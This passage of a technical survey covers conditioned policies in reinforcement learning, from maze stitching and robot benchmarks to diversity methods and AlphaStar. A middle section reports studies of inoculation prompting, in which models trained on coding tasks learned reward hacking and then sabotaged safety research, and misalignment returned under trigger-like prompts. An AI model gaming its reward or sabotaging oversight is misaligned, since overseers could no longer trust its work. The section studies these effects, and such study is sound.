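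Earlier studies had reported that cloning could stitch, but Ghugare and colleagues found that the usual maze datasets already contained most of the test pairs. They made new datasets in which each policy that collected data stayed within its own region of the maze. Two cloning methods did poorly on trips between regions. One was the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a history of states, actions and goals. Ten times as much data barely improved it, and extra layers made no difference.

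Their remedy is to change the training goals. They group similar states into clusters, find a recording that passes through the same cluster as the original goal, and use a later state from that recording as the new goal, so a step from A that originally had the goal B can now have the goal C. This helped the simpler of the two cloning methods in five of six maze tasks, and improved performance by up to 2.5 times across the full set of experiments. The remedy depends on a good measure of similarity, since two nearby points may have a wall between them.

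#### Is bootstrapping necessary?

In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) kept the goals the same but changed how the network represents states. Alongside behavioural cloning, they trained the network to predict its own representation of a state a random number of steps ahead. States that follow one another then get similar representations, so if state C often comes after state B, the policy gets a similar input whether the goal is B or C.

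On eight OGBench datasets, most of which require stitching, this raised the average success rate of cloning from 26% to 35%. An extra objective based on bootstrapping raised it to 32%, a contrastive objective raised it to 27%, and predicting only the next state did not raise it. Lawson and colleagues suggest that the contrastive objective pushes apart states from different recordings, which are the ones that stitching has to connect. Their own method never reached the most distant goals in the giant maze.

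Bortkiewicz and colleagues studied the question in their box-moving grid, where the agent collects its own data. They compared bootstrapping with *Monte Carlo* methods, such as contrastive reinforcement learning, which learn from what happened later in each trajectory.

In the exact-stitching test, the boxes had to reach the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, bootstrapping was almost perfect, while the Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. With four boxes, bootstrapping also failed completely. The agent tended to carry one box to the final quarter while others were still in the intermediate one, which created an arrangement it had never seen.

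In the generalised test, the agent had to move more boxes than in training, but every intermediate arrangement was familiar. Monte Carlo methods often did nearly as well as bootstrapping on this test. An agent trained with contrastive reinforcement learning to move three of four boxes still performed well when it had to move all four. Larger value networks narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both kinds of method, and network size affected that gap more than the choice of method did. A quasimetric network made the results worse, perhaps because every trip in this grid takes equally long in both directions.

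Stitching therefore doesn't strictly require bootstrapping, but any substitute must provide another way to learn that B lies on the way to C. The two findings on network size conflict less than they seem to, because Ghugare and colleagues enlarged a cloning policy that learned from fixed recordings, whereas Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged value networks for agents that could explore. Kobayashi and colleagues also had success with new combinations, in their case reordered subgoals.

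#### Stitching on a real robot

Zheng and colleagues also trained MQE on recordings of a real robot arm in which each recording showed a single task, such as putting one object on a plate. They then gave the policy a photograph of the finished result of several tasks, without any intermediate instructions. These are the numbers of complete successes in 15 trials:

| Method | One object | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects | Open a drawer, then put an item in it |
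|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQE | 12 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Cloning with a contrastive objective | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GCIQL | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloning | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over the four longer tasks together, MQE succeeded in 21 of 60 trials and the next best method in 8. The four-object result alone, two successes against none, would be weak evidence. On the single object, GCIQL was nearly as good as MQE, so testing only individual tasks would have missed most of the difference.

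### New rewards

Some tasks, such as keeping off the wet floor, need a reward instead of a target state. *Successor features*, an idea from 2017, handle them by describing each state with a list of features φ(s). For each policy, as Lawson and colleagues define them, they are the expected discounted totals of those features:

ψ(s) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …].

If a new reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = w·φ(s), the value of the policy is w·ψ(s), and nobody has to run or retrain it to find out. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot knows two routes to a door. The short one crosses a wet patch at step 2 and arrives at step 3, while the long one stays dry and arrives at step 6:

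| Route | Wet floor | Door | Value if the door earns 1 | Value if wet floor also costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Long | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The robot can switch to the long route as soon as someone states the new penalty. But it compares only the routes it already knows, and someone has to choose features that can express the rewards people will want to use.

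#### Turning a reward into a code

*Forward-backward representations* learn the features and a whole family of policies together. Let M(x|s,a,z) be the expected discounted number of visits to state x after action a, if the agent then follows the policy with code z. This is the occupancy measure without its factor of 1−γ. Two networks, F and B, approximate it as

M(x|s,a,z) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(x) ρ(x),

where ρ(x) is how common x is in the stored data. For any reward r, the Q-value is then

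Q(s,a) = Σₓ M(x|s,a,z) r(x) ≈ F(s,a,z)·z_r, with z_r = Σₓ ρ(x)B(x)r(x).

The vector z_r is the average of r(x)B(x) over stored states, and Li and colleagues use it to turn a reward into a code for their humanoid. This works because training makes the policy with code z choose the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z, which is the policy's own Q-value for the reward r when z = z_r. A policy that always picks the best action by its own Q-values is optimal, so the user gets the best policy for r without further training, as far as the approximation holds. A reward at a single state g gives a multiple of B(g), so reaching a goal is a special case.

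The code has far fewer entries than there are states, so two different rewards can give the same code and therefore the same behaviour. Also, if none of the states sampled for the average earns any reward, z_r is zero and carries no information about the task.

*Hilbert representations* use a simpler code, which is a direction on a map of states, as in METRA. The map is learned from recordings so that the straight-line distance between two states approximates the travel time between them. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that this distance is symmetric, a weakness it shares with METRA's.

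Forward-backward methods were difficult to apply to humanoids until researchers added a discriminator that keeps their movements close to motion-capture recordings of people. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) describes how Motivo, a model trained this way, can imitate motions, adopt poses and maximise combinations of rewards without task-specific training. Li and colleagues built on the same algorithm for their physical robot.

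A user may want to set limits instead of a single reward, for example to run at a certain speed while using less than a certain amount of energy. *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (Li, Rozada and Ribeiro, 2026) extends successor features to handle such limits. It represents a policy as a vector, the average of its features over the states it visits and the actions it takes there. One network infers this vector from samples of behaviour, and others turn it back into a policy and predict its return for each objective. A contrastive loss places policies with similar returns close together, so a program can search the space step by step for a vector that meets the user's limits. The user can set new limits, but only on objectives whose returns were in the training data.

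### Changed surroundings

The starting point, the background or the ground can change even when goals and rewards stay the same. Learning several solutions to one task may help if a change rules one of them out. GenDa, Park and colleagues' skill-discovery method, instead limits what the policy can learn from its input by giving it the compressed state described earlier, which mostly leaves out position.

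An encoder learns this compressed state, ℓ, from the full state s by maximising

I(ℓ;s) − I(ℓ;φ(s)),

where φ is GenDa's map of the environment. The first term keeps information about the state, and the second removes whatever φ already contains. In practice, a decoder tries to reconstruct s from ℓ and φ(s) together. Since φ(s) already provides the position, the encoder can save its limited capacity for the rest. The upper-level controller, which chooses the skills, still receives the full state.

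Besides the random starts described earlier, Park and colleagues tested the skills in mazes. They trained the upper-level controller on random starts and goals, then tested it on one difficult pair. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Robot and maze | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, easy | 34 | 19 | 78 |
| Humanoid, hard | 1 | 0 | 41 |
| Quadruped, easy | 14 | 2 | 33 |
| Quadruped, hard | 0 | 0 | 13 |
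| Dog, easy | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| Dog, hard | 0 | 0 | 35 |

These figures average only four runs, which varied a lot in some cases. GenDa also differs from METRA in how it relabels old data, so the table does not isolate the effect of the compressed input, but a separate test on the quadruped does. Without the compression, the robot still covered a lot of ground in training but struggled from random starting points. It was slow to learn useful skills without the relabelling.

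The gains were smaller with camera images. The humanoid succeeded 30% of the time from random starts, compared with 18% for CSF. The quadruped kept 62% of its coverage when the researchers replaced the background with colour gradients it had not seen, compared with 23% without the compression. The method can only remove what φ has captured, and Park and colleagues trained without the random image changes that usually make vision more robust.

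Hiding information would be a mistake where the policy needs it. A robot on stairs has to adapt its steps, even though its goal may be the same as on flat ground. For a humanoid, *P-BFM* (2026) therefore uses forward-backward learning to build a space of codes that do not depend on the terrain, and trains a policy that perceives the terrain to carry them out. A user can turn a reward into a code without considering the terrain, and the policy adjusts the robot's steps to it.

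## What changes when training data say how or why the agent acted?

A goal input specifies what a policy should achieve. The labels on a recording can also describe how the agent acted, such as how fast it worked or what it scored. They can also give the reason it acted that way, for example that a user had asked for a wrong answer.

Suppose half the recordings in a dataset come from careful drivers, who brake before a bend 90% of the time, and half from careless drivers, who brake 20% of the time. A policy cloned from the whole dataset learns the average, so it brakes 55% of the time. If each recording is labelled "careful" or "careless", the policy can learn the two behaviours separately. The careless recordings need not make careful driving worse, and may even improve it, because they include situations that careful drivers rarely get into. An inferred code could also separate the two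 behaviours, but nobody would know in advance which code meant "careful".

Designers use such labels in two ways. When the policy runs, they can give it the label for the best behaviour. They can also attach a label to unwanted behaviour during training and leave that label out afterwards, hoping that the behaviour will appear only when the label is present.

### Asking for a high return

An agent's return is the simplest label for how well it did. In *upside-down reinforcement learning*, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2019, a network learns to predict the recorded action from the state and the return that followed. The decision transformer (2021), described earlier with goals as input, originally used returns in the same way. Both methods are cloning conditioned on a return instead of a goal, so they need no value function.

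Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that this fails when results are partly random. In their example, a safe action always pays 1. A gamble pays either 1 or −6 with equal probability, so on average it pays −2.5. The recorded agent chose each equally often. (It also had a second gamble, which never pays exactly 1 and so doesn't matter here.) If the user asks for a return of 1, the policy copies the episodes that paid 1, and some of those were lucky gambles:

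P(gamble | return of 1) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = ⅓.

The policy's average return is therefore ⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 ≈ −0.17, although it could have had 1 every time. More data would not help, because one third is the correct proportion. The size of the loss depends on how often the recorded agent gambled:

| Gambles in the recordings | Gambles when the user asks for 1 | Average return |
|---|---|---|
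| 10% | 5% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 33% | −0.17 |
| 90% | 82% | −1.86 |

Paster and colleagues prove when a policy of this kind can reliably deliver the outcome it is asked for. With unlimited data, it can do so exactly when

p(sₜ | s₀,a₀,…,aₜ₋₁, outcome) = p(sₜ | s₀,a₀,…,aₜ₋₁),

which means that knowing the outcome must add nothing to a prediction of what the environment will do next. The gamble breaks this condition. It normally succeeds half the time, but among the episodes that paid 1 it succeeded every time. A final state can depend on luck too, so goal-conditioned cloning has the same weakness. Q-learning avoids it by averaging over the good and bad results of an action.

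Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar episodes. A network first sorts the episodes into clusters, and its training favours clusters that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises those that help to predict the environment's response. In the example, the safe action and the gamble would fall into different clusters, with average returns of 1 and −2.5, so a request for a return of 1 would always produce the safe action.

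They compared ESPER with the decision transformer and with conservative Q-learning, an offline method that learns values. These are the best average scores, out of a possible 1:

| Task | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Simplified 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the opponent sometimes failed to block the rightmost column, and half of the recordings came from a player who used only that column. The decision transformer's best score in this game is much lower in the paper's text, at 0.2. In 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle, twenty times as much data did not improve the decision transformer. ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its results vary with how the clustering turns out.

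The *advantage* of an action is another label that averages out luck. If the safe action and the gamble are equally common, the state's average value is −0.75, so the safe action has an advantage of +1.75 and the gamble −1.75. A policy trained on these labels and conditioned on a positive advantage will always choose the safe action. But computing advantages requires estimating values, which return conditioning was meant to avoid.

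### Labelling the reward function

Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use a label that describes the reward function rather than the return, so luck cannot distort it. Many reward functions for robots combine several parts, such as speed minus a penalty for effort. Suppose a robot moves at speed 3 with effort 2. If the penalty per unit of effort is 1, the reward for that step is 3 − 2 = 1. The same step would have a reward of 2 if the penalty were 0.5, and −1 if it were 2.

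The algorithm stores the parts of the reward separately, so it can recompute the reward of any past step under a different penalty. The agent always acts under the main reward function. In training, about half of the updates use that function and the rest use altered ones. The policy and the value function receive a label identifying the reward function in use. This resembles hindsight relabelling, but with a reward function instead of a goal.

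Nauman and colleagues found that with the extra rewards, performance on the main task rose by about 10% across 23 simulated control tasks, and by a similar amount on nine tasks with camera images. On tasks with a simulated dog, a version that used rewards from related tasks learned more than twice as fast.

Removing the label while keeping the same data and rewards significantly reduced performance. Without the label, the network has to fit several conflicting values for the same step. Three different ways of supplying the label worked about equally well. The network must also be large enough to represent many value functions, and a small one with 0.3 million parameters gained nothing.

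Users can also change the label after training, for example to ask for a different running speed. On three tasks, the average score for such requests was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for an agent trained on a single reward. The score fell as the requests moved further from the main task, since the agent had never acted on them.

### Speed, quality and mistakes

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used labels to train a robot policy on recordings of very uneven quality. Besides the instruction, subtask and subgoal images described earlier, the prompts of *π0.7* (April 2026) contain three labels:

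- *Speed* is the length of the episode, rounded to the nearest 500 steps.
- *Quality* is a score from 1 to 5, which a person assigns.
- *Mistake* records whether the robot made an error in that part of the episode, again in a person's judgement.

When the robot runs, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and an episode length shorter than that of about 85% of the recorded episodes of that task. Training omits all three labels in 15% of examples and includes subgoal images in 25%, so the policy can also work without them.

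*π0.7* learns by imitation, maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions without receiving any reward. But some of the recordings come from π\*0.6, an earlier model that Physical Intelligence trained by reinforcement learning into separate specialists. *π0.7* therefore picks up part of what those specialists learned through reinforcement learning.

#### With and without the labels

*π0.7* was about as successful as the specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and it finished more laundry and boxes per hour. A version without the three labels did worse on all the tasks, especially in successes per hour, and so did a version without recordings of robots acting on their own. The second version lacked failures and ordinary test runs as well as the specialists' data, so the comparison does not measure what reinforcement learning alone contributed.

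The clearest test of the labels involved folding T-shirts and shorts. The researchers ranked the human recordings by quality and speed, then trained pairs of models, one with the labels and one without, on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them. The models with labels improved with each increase in data, even though the added recordings were worse, while the extra data could make the models without labels perform worse. Both models in each pair had the same recordings, so the labels must account for the difference.

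However, a quality score can also reflect luck. If a hasty grasp works half the time, the episodes in which it worked may receive a 5, and a policy conditioned on a 5 may copy the hasty grasp. The robot would then fail more often than a score of 5 implies, for the same reason as in the gamble. The published experiments do not measure how often this happens.

#### Unseen tasks

*π0.7* often succeeded at short tasks for which nobody had deliberately collected data, such as scooping rice into a cooker or wiping headphones. It succeeded 60–80% of the time on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot, compared with over 90% on many familiar ones. One unseen pairing was folding a shirt with a pair of large industrial arms, for which the training data contained no laundry tasks. The policy succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as ten expert operators who were also new to the task on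 those arms (80.6%).

The robot failed at longer unseen tasks when it received only the overall instruction. It could cook a sweet potato in an air fryer only when a person gave it one step at a time. The researchers then trained an upper-level policy on records of this coaching to issue the steps, and it worked about as well as the person.

Subgoal images helped with some unfamiliar requests. The training data showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never the reverse, and *π0.7* did the reverse task reliably only with the images. On the short unseen tasks, the images made little difference and variety in the training data mattered more. Removing the most varied 20% of the robot data reduced performance much more than removing a random 20%.

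The experiments that removed the speed, quality and mistake labels used only familiar tasks, so they do not show that these labels help with unseen ones. It is also hard to establish what counts as unseen, because the dataset is so large that it may contain related behaviour under another name or as part of another task.

### Naming the unwanted behaviour

A language model is also a policy, whose state is the text so far and whose actions are the next pieces of text. Its label can be a *system prompt*, an instruction placed before the conversation. In *inoculation prompting*, developers write in the training prompt that an unwanted behaviour is wanted or allowed, then remove this prompt when people use the model.

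In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. With no added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary prompts in English, though often still in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When the instruction was added only to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

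They explain this by how surprising the answers are to the model. Suppose the model gives Spanish a probability p of 1% after an ordinary prompt and 95% after the instruction. If there are only two options, the training signal that raises the score of Spanish is proportional to 1 − p, which falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The model then has little left to learn about speaking Spanish, but it still has to learn the capitals.

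Another experiment supports this account. The researchers first taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then inoculated about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A similar prompt for Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, likewise found that prompts inoculate better if they elicit the behaviour more strongly before training.

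The main practical use is to reduce *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues added the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that have this effect. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, but the broad misalignment almost disappeared. With the insecure code, a similar-looking prompt that did not mention bad behaviour had no such benefit.

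#### Reward hacking

Those experiments used supervised training on fixed answers. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested the method in reinforcement learning at Anthropic. Their coding tasks allowed *reward hacking*, earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. A training prompt that presented hacking as acceptable largely prevented these behaviours, although the models still hacked.

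Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, put the reduction in misalignment at 75–90%. The models in that study produced their own training answers under the prompt, reasoned in writing throughout, and took the final tests without the prompt. Ordinary safety training on chats was less effective, removing the misalignment in chat-like tests but leaving up to 70% of it in tests where the model acted as an agent. Dubiński and colleagues say Anthropic has started using inoculation when training its Claude models.

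Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, with five runs per condition. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned, but those trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. In a 2026 replication that Jose and Stastny discuss, however, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

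Jose and Stastny also tried to supply the explanation in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this view, even when challenged, and approved of its own hacks. But during reinforcement learning it became more misaligned than the reward-hacking models trained without the documents. Average misalignment scores for individual runs were 0.37–0.55 with the documents and 0.25–0.36 without them.

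The explanation therefore worked as a label on each training example but not as a general belief. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents could not override an existing association between hacking and bad behaviour. Similar documents did create a new association between hacking and certain ethical views.

### When the behaviour comes back

If training ties a behaviour to a label, a prompt that resembles the label may bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues found that this happens, and that some unexpected prompts do it too. They inoculated GPT-4.1 with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt while training it on insecure code. The model later gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, such as an instruction to be truth-seeking. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

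In a second experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those answers. Inoculation meant adding the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. In seven of ten runs, the inoculated model gave that name at most 1% of the time when it had no system prompt. With the training prompt restored, it did so almost every time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the behaviour back, so the model had tied the behaviour partly to the prompt's wording rather than its meaning. Results varied widely between runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts brought the behaviour back.

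Stating a reason can fail in the same way. In one dataset, users asked for insecure code to use in teaching. GPT-4.1 seemed aligned after training on this dataset, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the test questions also mentioned a class.

The design of the training affects how strongly the behaviour returns. In another experiment, models learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. These are the shares of misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the training prompt was present:

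| Model | Who wrote the training answers | Written reasoning in the training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model | No | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | No | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model | No | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model | Removed before training | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model | Yes | 3% |

Reinforcement learning at Anthropic uses both the model's own answers and written reasoning, which may help to explain the good results there. But a third model, Qwen3-32B, did not benefit from learning from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues used only supervised training, so their experiments do not show how often the behaviour returns after reinforcement learning.

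Researchers have proposed two ways to make such triggers rarer. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain the unwanted behaviour. It gives the clean examples varied prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated statements and instructions that contradict the inoculation prompt. The model is therefore trained on many prompts that are not paired with the unwanted behaviour, some of them similar in wording to the inoculation prompt.

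In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the prompt with a small set of extra weights. They first train these weights to produce the unwanted behaviour, then freeze them while a second set learns the task, and finally discard the first set. This also works when no prompt can elicit the behaviour, for example because the model refuses or lacks the ability. In three experiments that tested for unexpected triggers, the simplest version left fewer and weaker ones than inoculation prompting. But on average across all nine experiments in the paper, it preserved less of the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep. Two variants preserved more of it but left more triggers.

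## Does a latent variable make behaviour more diverse without making it worse?

The labels in the previous section separated good behaviour from bad. A latent code can also separate several good ways of doing the same task, so the agent has an alternative if one stops working. Reinforcement learning on its own tends to settle on a single solution, because finding a second one doesn't increase the return. Skill discovery without a task reward produces distinct behaviours, but many of them are useless. Researchers have tried several ways of getting behaviours that are both distinct and useful, and how well these work depends partly on how one measures diversity.

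### Four measures of diversity

Suppose the robot's task is to leave the room with four doors. It earns a return of 10 by the north door, 9 by the east or west door, 8 by the south door, and 0 if it stays inside. It has four codes, and one could score them in four ways:

- *State coverage* is the number of different places the robot visits, here the number of doors it uses.
- *Classifier separability* is how often a classifier that sees the whole run, including the robot's posture, can identify the code.
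- The *quality-diversity score* divides behaviour into cells that the designer has chosen, here one for each door, and adds up the best return found in each cell.
- The *Vendi Score* is the effective number of different skills.

To compute the Vendi Score, one chooses a function that rates the similarity of two skills, with 1 for identical skills, and puts the ratings for all n skills in a matrix K. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

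VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ).

It is n if the skills have nothing in common and 1 if they are all the same. Two skills with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, so they count as 1.75 skills. In the table below, the similarity function compares how often each code leads to each exit:

| What the four codes do | Doors used | Classifier accuracy | Quality-diversity score | Vendi Score |
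|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each leads to its own door | 4 | 100% | 36 | 4 |
| Each picks a door at random | 4 | 25% | 36 | 1 |
| Two lead north, two lead south | 2 | 50% | 18 | 2 |
| Each makes the robot lean a different way in the middle of the room | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 |

Coverage and the quality-diversity score are the same in the top two rows, although the user can choose the door only in the first. The classifier is as accurate when the robot only leans as when it uses all four doors. The Vendi Score differs between these two cases only because its similarity function compares exits. If it compared postures, the leaning robot would score 4. Of the four measures, only the quality-diversity score depends on the return, but it can still be higher for more doors with worse returns. Four doors with a return of 6 each would score higher than two doors with a return of 10 each.

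*VendiRL* argues that every diversity objective assumes one idea of what makes skills different. Some methods reward skills that an observer can tell apart, and others reward skills that end up far apart in time. With a similarity function based on how much the visited regions overlap, eight untrained skills had a Vendi Score of 2.6, and eight trained to maximise mutual information scored 7.6. The paper also uses the score as a reward for an agent moving in a small square. With one similarity function the skills spread out in different directions, with another they pushed away from each other, and with a third they differed in how widely they roamed. The agent had no task, so the experiment doesn't show how this diversity affects performance.

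### Why reward and diversity conflict

The simplest way to combine the two aims is to add the skill-discovery bonus to the task reward:

r_total = r_task + β [log q(z|s) − log p(z)].

The bonus can make behaviour worse because good solutions often have states in common. Suppose the only way out of the room is a corridor 10 steps long, with a reward of 1 at the end. The robot behaves the same way in the corridor under every code, so the bonus there is 0. If it instead stays in a corner that belongs to its current code, it earns up to β log 4, or 1.39β, at every step. With β = 0.1, ten steps in the corner are worth up to 1.39, while ten steps along the corridor are worth 1. The robot will therefore learn to stay in the room, in a different corner for each of the four codes. Any β below about 0.07 would make leaving the better choice in this example, but the right value depends on the length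 of the corridor and the size of the reward, which the designer may not know.

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe two related problems in *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*. The bonus discourages exploration, as Gregor and colleagues had found without a task reward, and if the task gives a reward only on success, there is no task reward at first to offset this. The agent can also get the bonus through useless differences, such as reaching for a different wrong object under each code.

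### Paying the bonus only for good performance

SMERL, the algorithm of Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, makes the bonus conditional on doing the task well. The reward is

r_total = r_task + α · 1[R ≥ R* − ε] · [log q(z|s) − log p(z)],

where R is the return of the whole run, R* is the best return of an ordinary agent trained beforehand, and the indicator 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If R* is 100 and ε is 10, a run that scores 92 earns the bonus and one that scores 85 does not. Staying in the corner no longer pays, because a robot that never leaves the room loses the bonus as well as the task reward.

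Kumar and colleagues aimed for robustness, and they prove that, with enough latent codes, such a policy can cope with changes to its environment that meet two conditions. The best behaviour after the change must have earned a return within ε of the best possible before it, and it must produce the same movements in both environments. An obstacle on the shortest path meets these conditions if a slightly longer path is still open.

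They trained simulated robots with five codes in an unchanged environment. They then added an obstacle, pushed on a joint or switched off some of the motors. The robot tried each code once and kept the one with the highest return. These are the returns of a two-legged walker when a force acted briefly on one joint:

| Force | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 | Code 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in training) | 894 | 855 | 794 | 854 | 856 |
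| 30 | 884 | 810 | 384 | 243 | 838 |
| 50 | 788 | 19 | 381 | 656 | 185 |
| 70 | 475 | 514 | 28 | 55 | 6 |
| 90 | 35 | 39 | 30 | 122 | 3 |

All five solutions were good in training, but at a force of 50 only two still worked reasonably well. The table comes from a single training run, and code 2's jump from 19 to 514 under a stronger push suggests the individual figures are noisy. The alternatives also did not always matter, since the same code was best at every obstacle height for the cheetah robot.

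Having five attempts is an advantage, so Kumar and colleagues also gave five attempts to an agent with five codes and no bonus. This agent usually did better than an agent with one policy, and SMERL did as well as or better than both in all nine combinations of robot and disturbance. Adding the bonus directly to the reward usually worked no better than SMERL, but it did beat SMERL when the walker's motors failed. Under large disturbances, all the methods failed in most of the tests. Kumar and colleagues used one of the obstacle tests to help choose α and ε, so obstacles were not entirely new to the method.

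#### Setting the price in advance

DOMiNO, from Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, turns the condition into an explicit constraint. It describes each policy i by a vector ψᵢ, the average positions and velocities of the robot's joints while it follows that policy. It then maximises

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖², subject to every policy earning at least α times the best return.

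The first policy learns from the task reward alone, and its return is used as the estimate of the best return. Each other policy i also receives a diversity reward, φ(s,a)·(ψᵢ − ψⱼ), where φ(s,a) holds the current positions and velocities and j is the policy most similar to i. If policy i already holds one leg higher than policy j does, lifting that leg further increases its diversity reward.

A weight that changes during training balances the task reward against the diversity reward. According to *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024), the weight shifts towards the task reward while a policy's return is below the required level, and towards the diversity reward once the return is above it. The designer therefore chooses how much performance to give up, and the algorithm finds the weight.

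One version also lets the user choose how different the policies should be. It multiplies the diversity reward by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the distance to the nearest other policy and ℓ₀ is the distance the user wants. At half that distance the factor is 0.875, so the reward still pushes the policies apart. The factor is 0 at ℓ₀ and negative beyond it, where the reward pulls the policies back together.

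When a walker was rewarded only for standing up, ten policies trained with α = 0.9 learned to stand on both legs, to stand on either leg with the other lifted forwards or backwards, to spread their legs and to stamp. Zahavy and colleagues then kept the same diversity reward and compared ways of balancing it against the task reward. With a fixed weight, small changes to the weight switched the policies abruptly from all diversity and no quality to the reverse. SMERL's rule could match DOMiNO after careful tuning, but the best setting for ten policies gave no diversity with other numbers of policies. DOMiNO changed smoothly with α, and a lower α gave more diverse policies. More diversity therefore meant lower quality in this test, but the designer could choose how much quality to give up.

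DOMiNO's policies were also more robust to changes in the robot and its surroundings. Zahavy and colleagues ran all ten policies in each changed environment and kept the best. Under small changes, the best policy performed about as well as a single policy trained only on the task, and under larger ones it received 1.5 to 2 times as much reward. They note that such ratios can mislead when every method performs about equally well or badly.

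#### How much performance to give up

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that every skill be nearly optimal. Its method, URSA, trained a real four-legged robot for five hours. A network compresses the robot's average posture into two numbers. Each code sets a target for those numbers, and the policy must earn as much reward as it can while matching the target. In simulation, the resulting skills covered four times as many combinations of average joint angles as the comparison methods did, including a relative of DOMiNO with eight near-optimal skills.

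The researchers then disabled joints and whole legs. URSA was the best method in 5 of 9 simulated cases and 3 of 5 real ones, with only two training runs on the real robot. In simulation, URSA did better than the near-optimal skills when an upper-leg joint failed, but worse under more severe damage, such as the loss of a whole leg. Grillotti and colleagues suggest that URSA's skills often share a gait because they share one network, so many of them can depend on the same leg. Skills that cover a wide range of postures can therefore still fail under the same damage.

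### Taking the variety from people

The methods above have to invent alternative behaviours, but in 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar took them from human players. It played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight, with about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why trial and error was not enough. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will lose more games if it starts building aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Reinforcement learning therefore removes the new strategy before the agent has learned to use it well.

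AlphaStar's policy, π(a|s,z), is conditioned on z, a summary of the strategy in one human game. The summary lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and which units, buildings and upgrades were present at any time in the game. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, the agent received a z from a human game and sometimes an extra reward, which increased as its build order and list of units came closer to those in z. A separate penalty kept the policy close to the one it had learned by imitation.

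To see how much each use of human data helped, Vinyals and colleagues added them one at a time. Elo is a rating of playing strength:

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with the strategy summary z as well | 1,540 |

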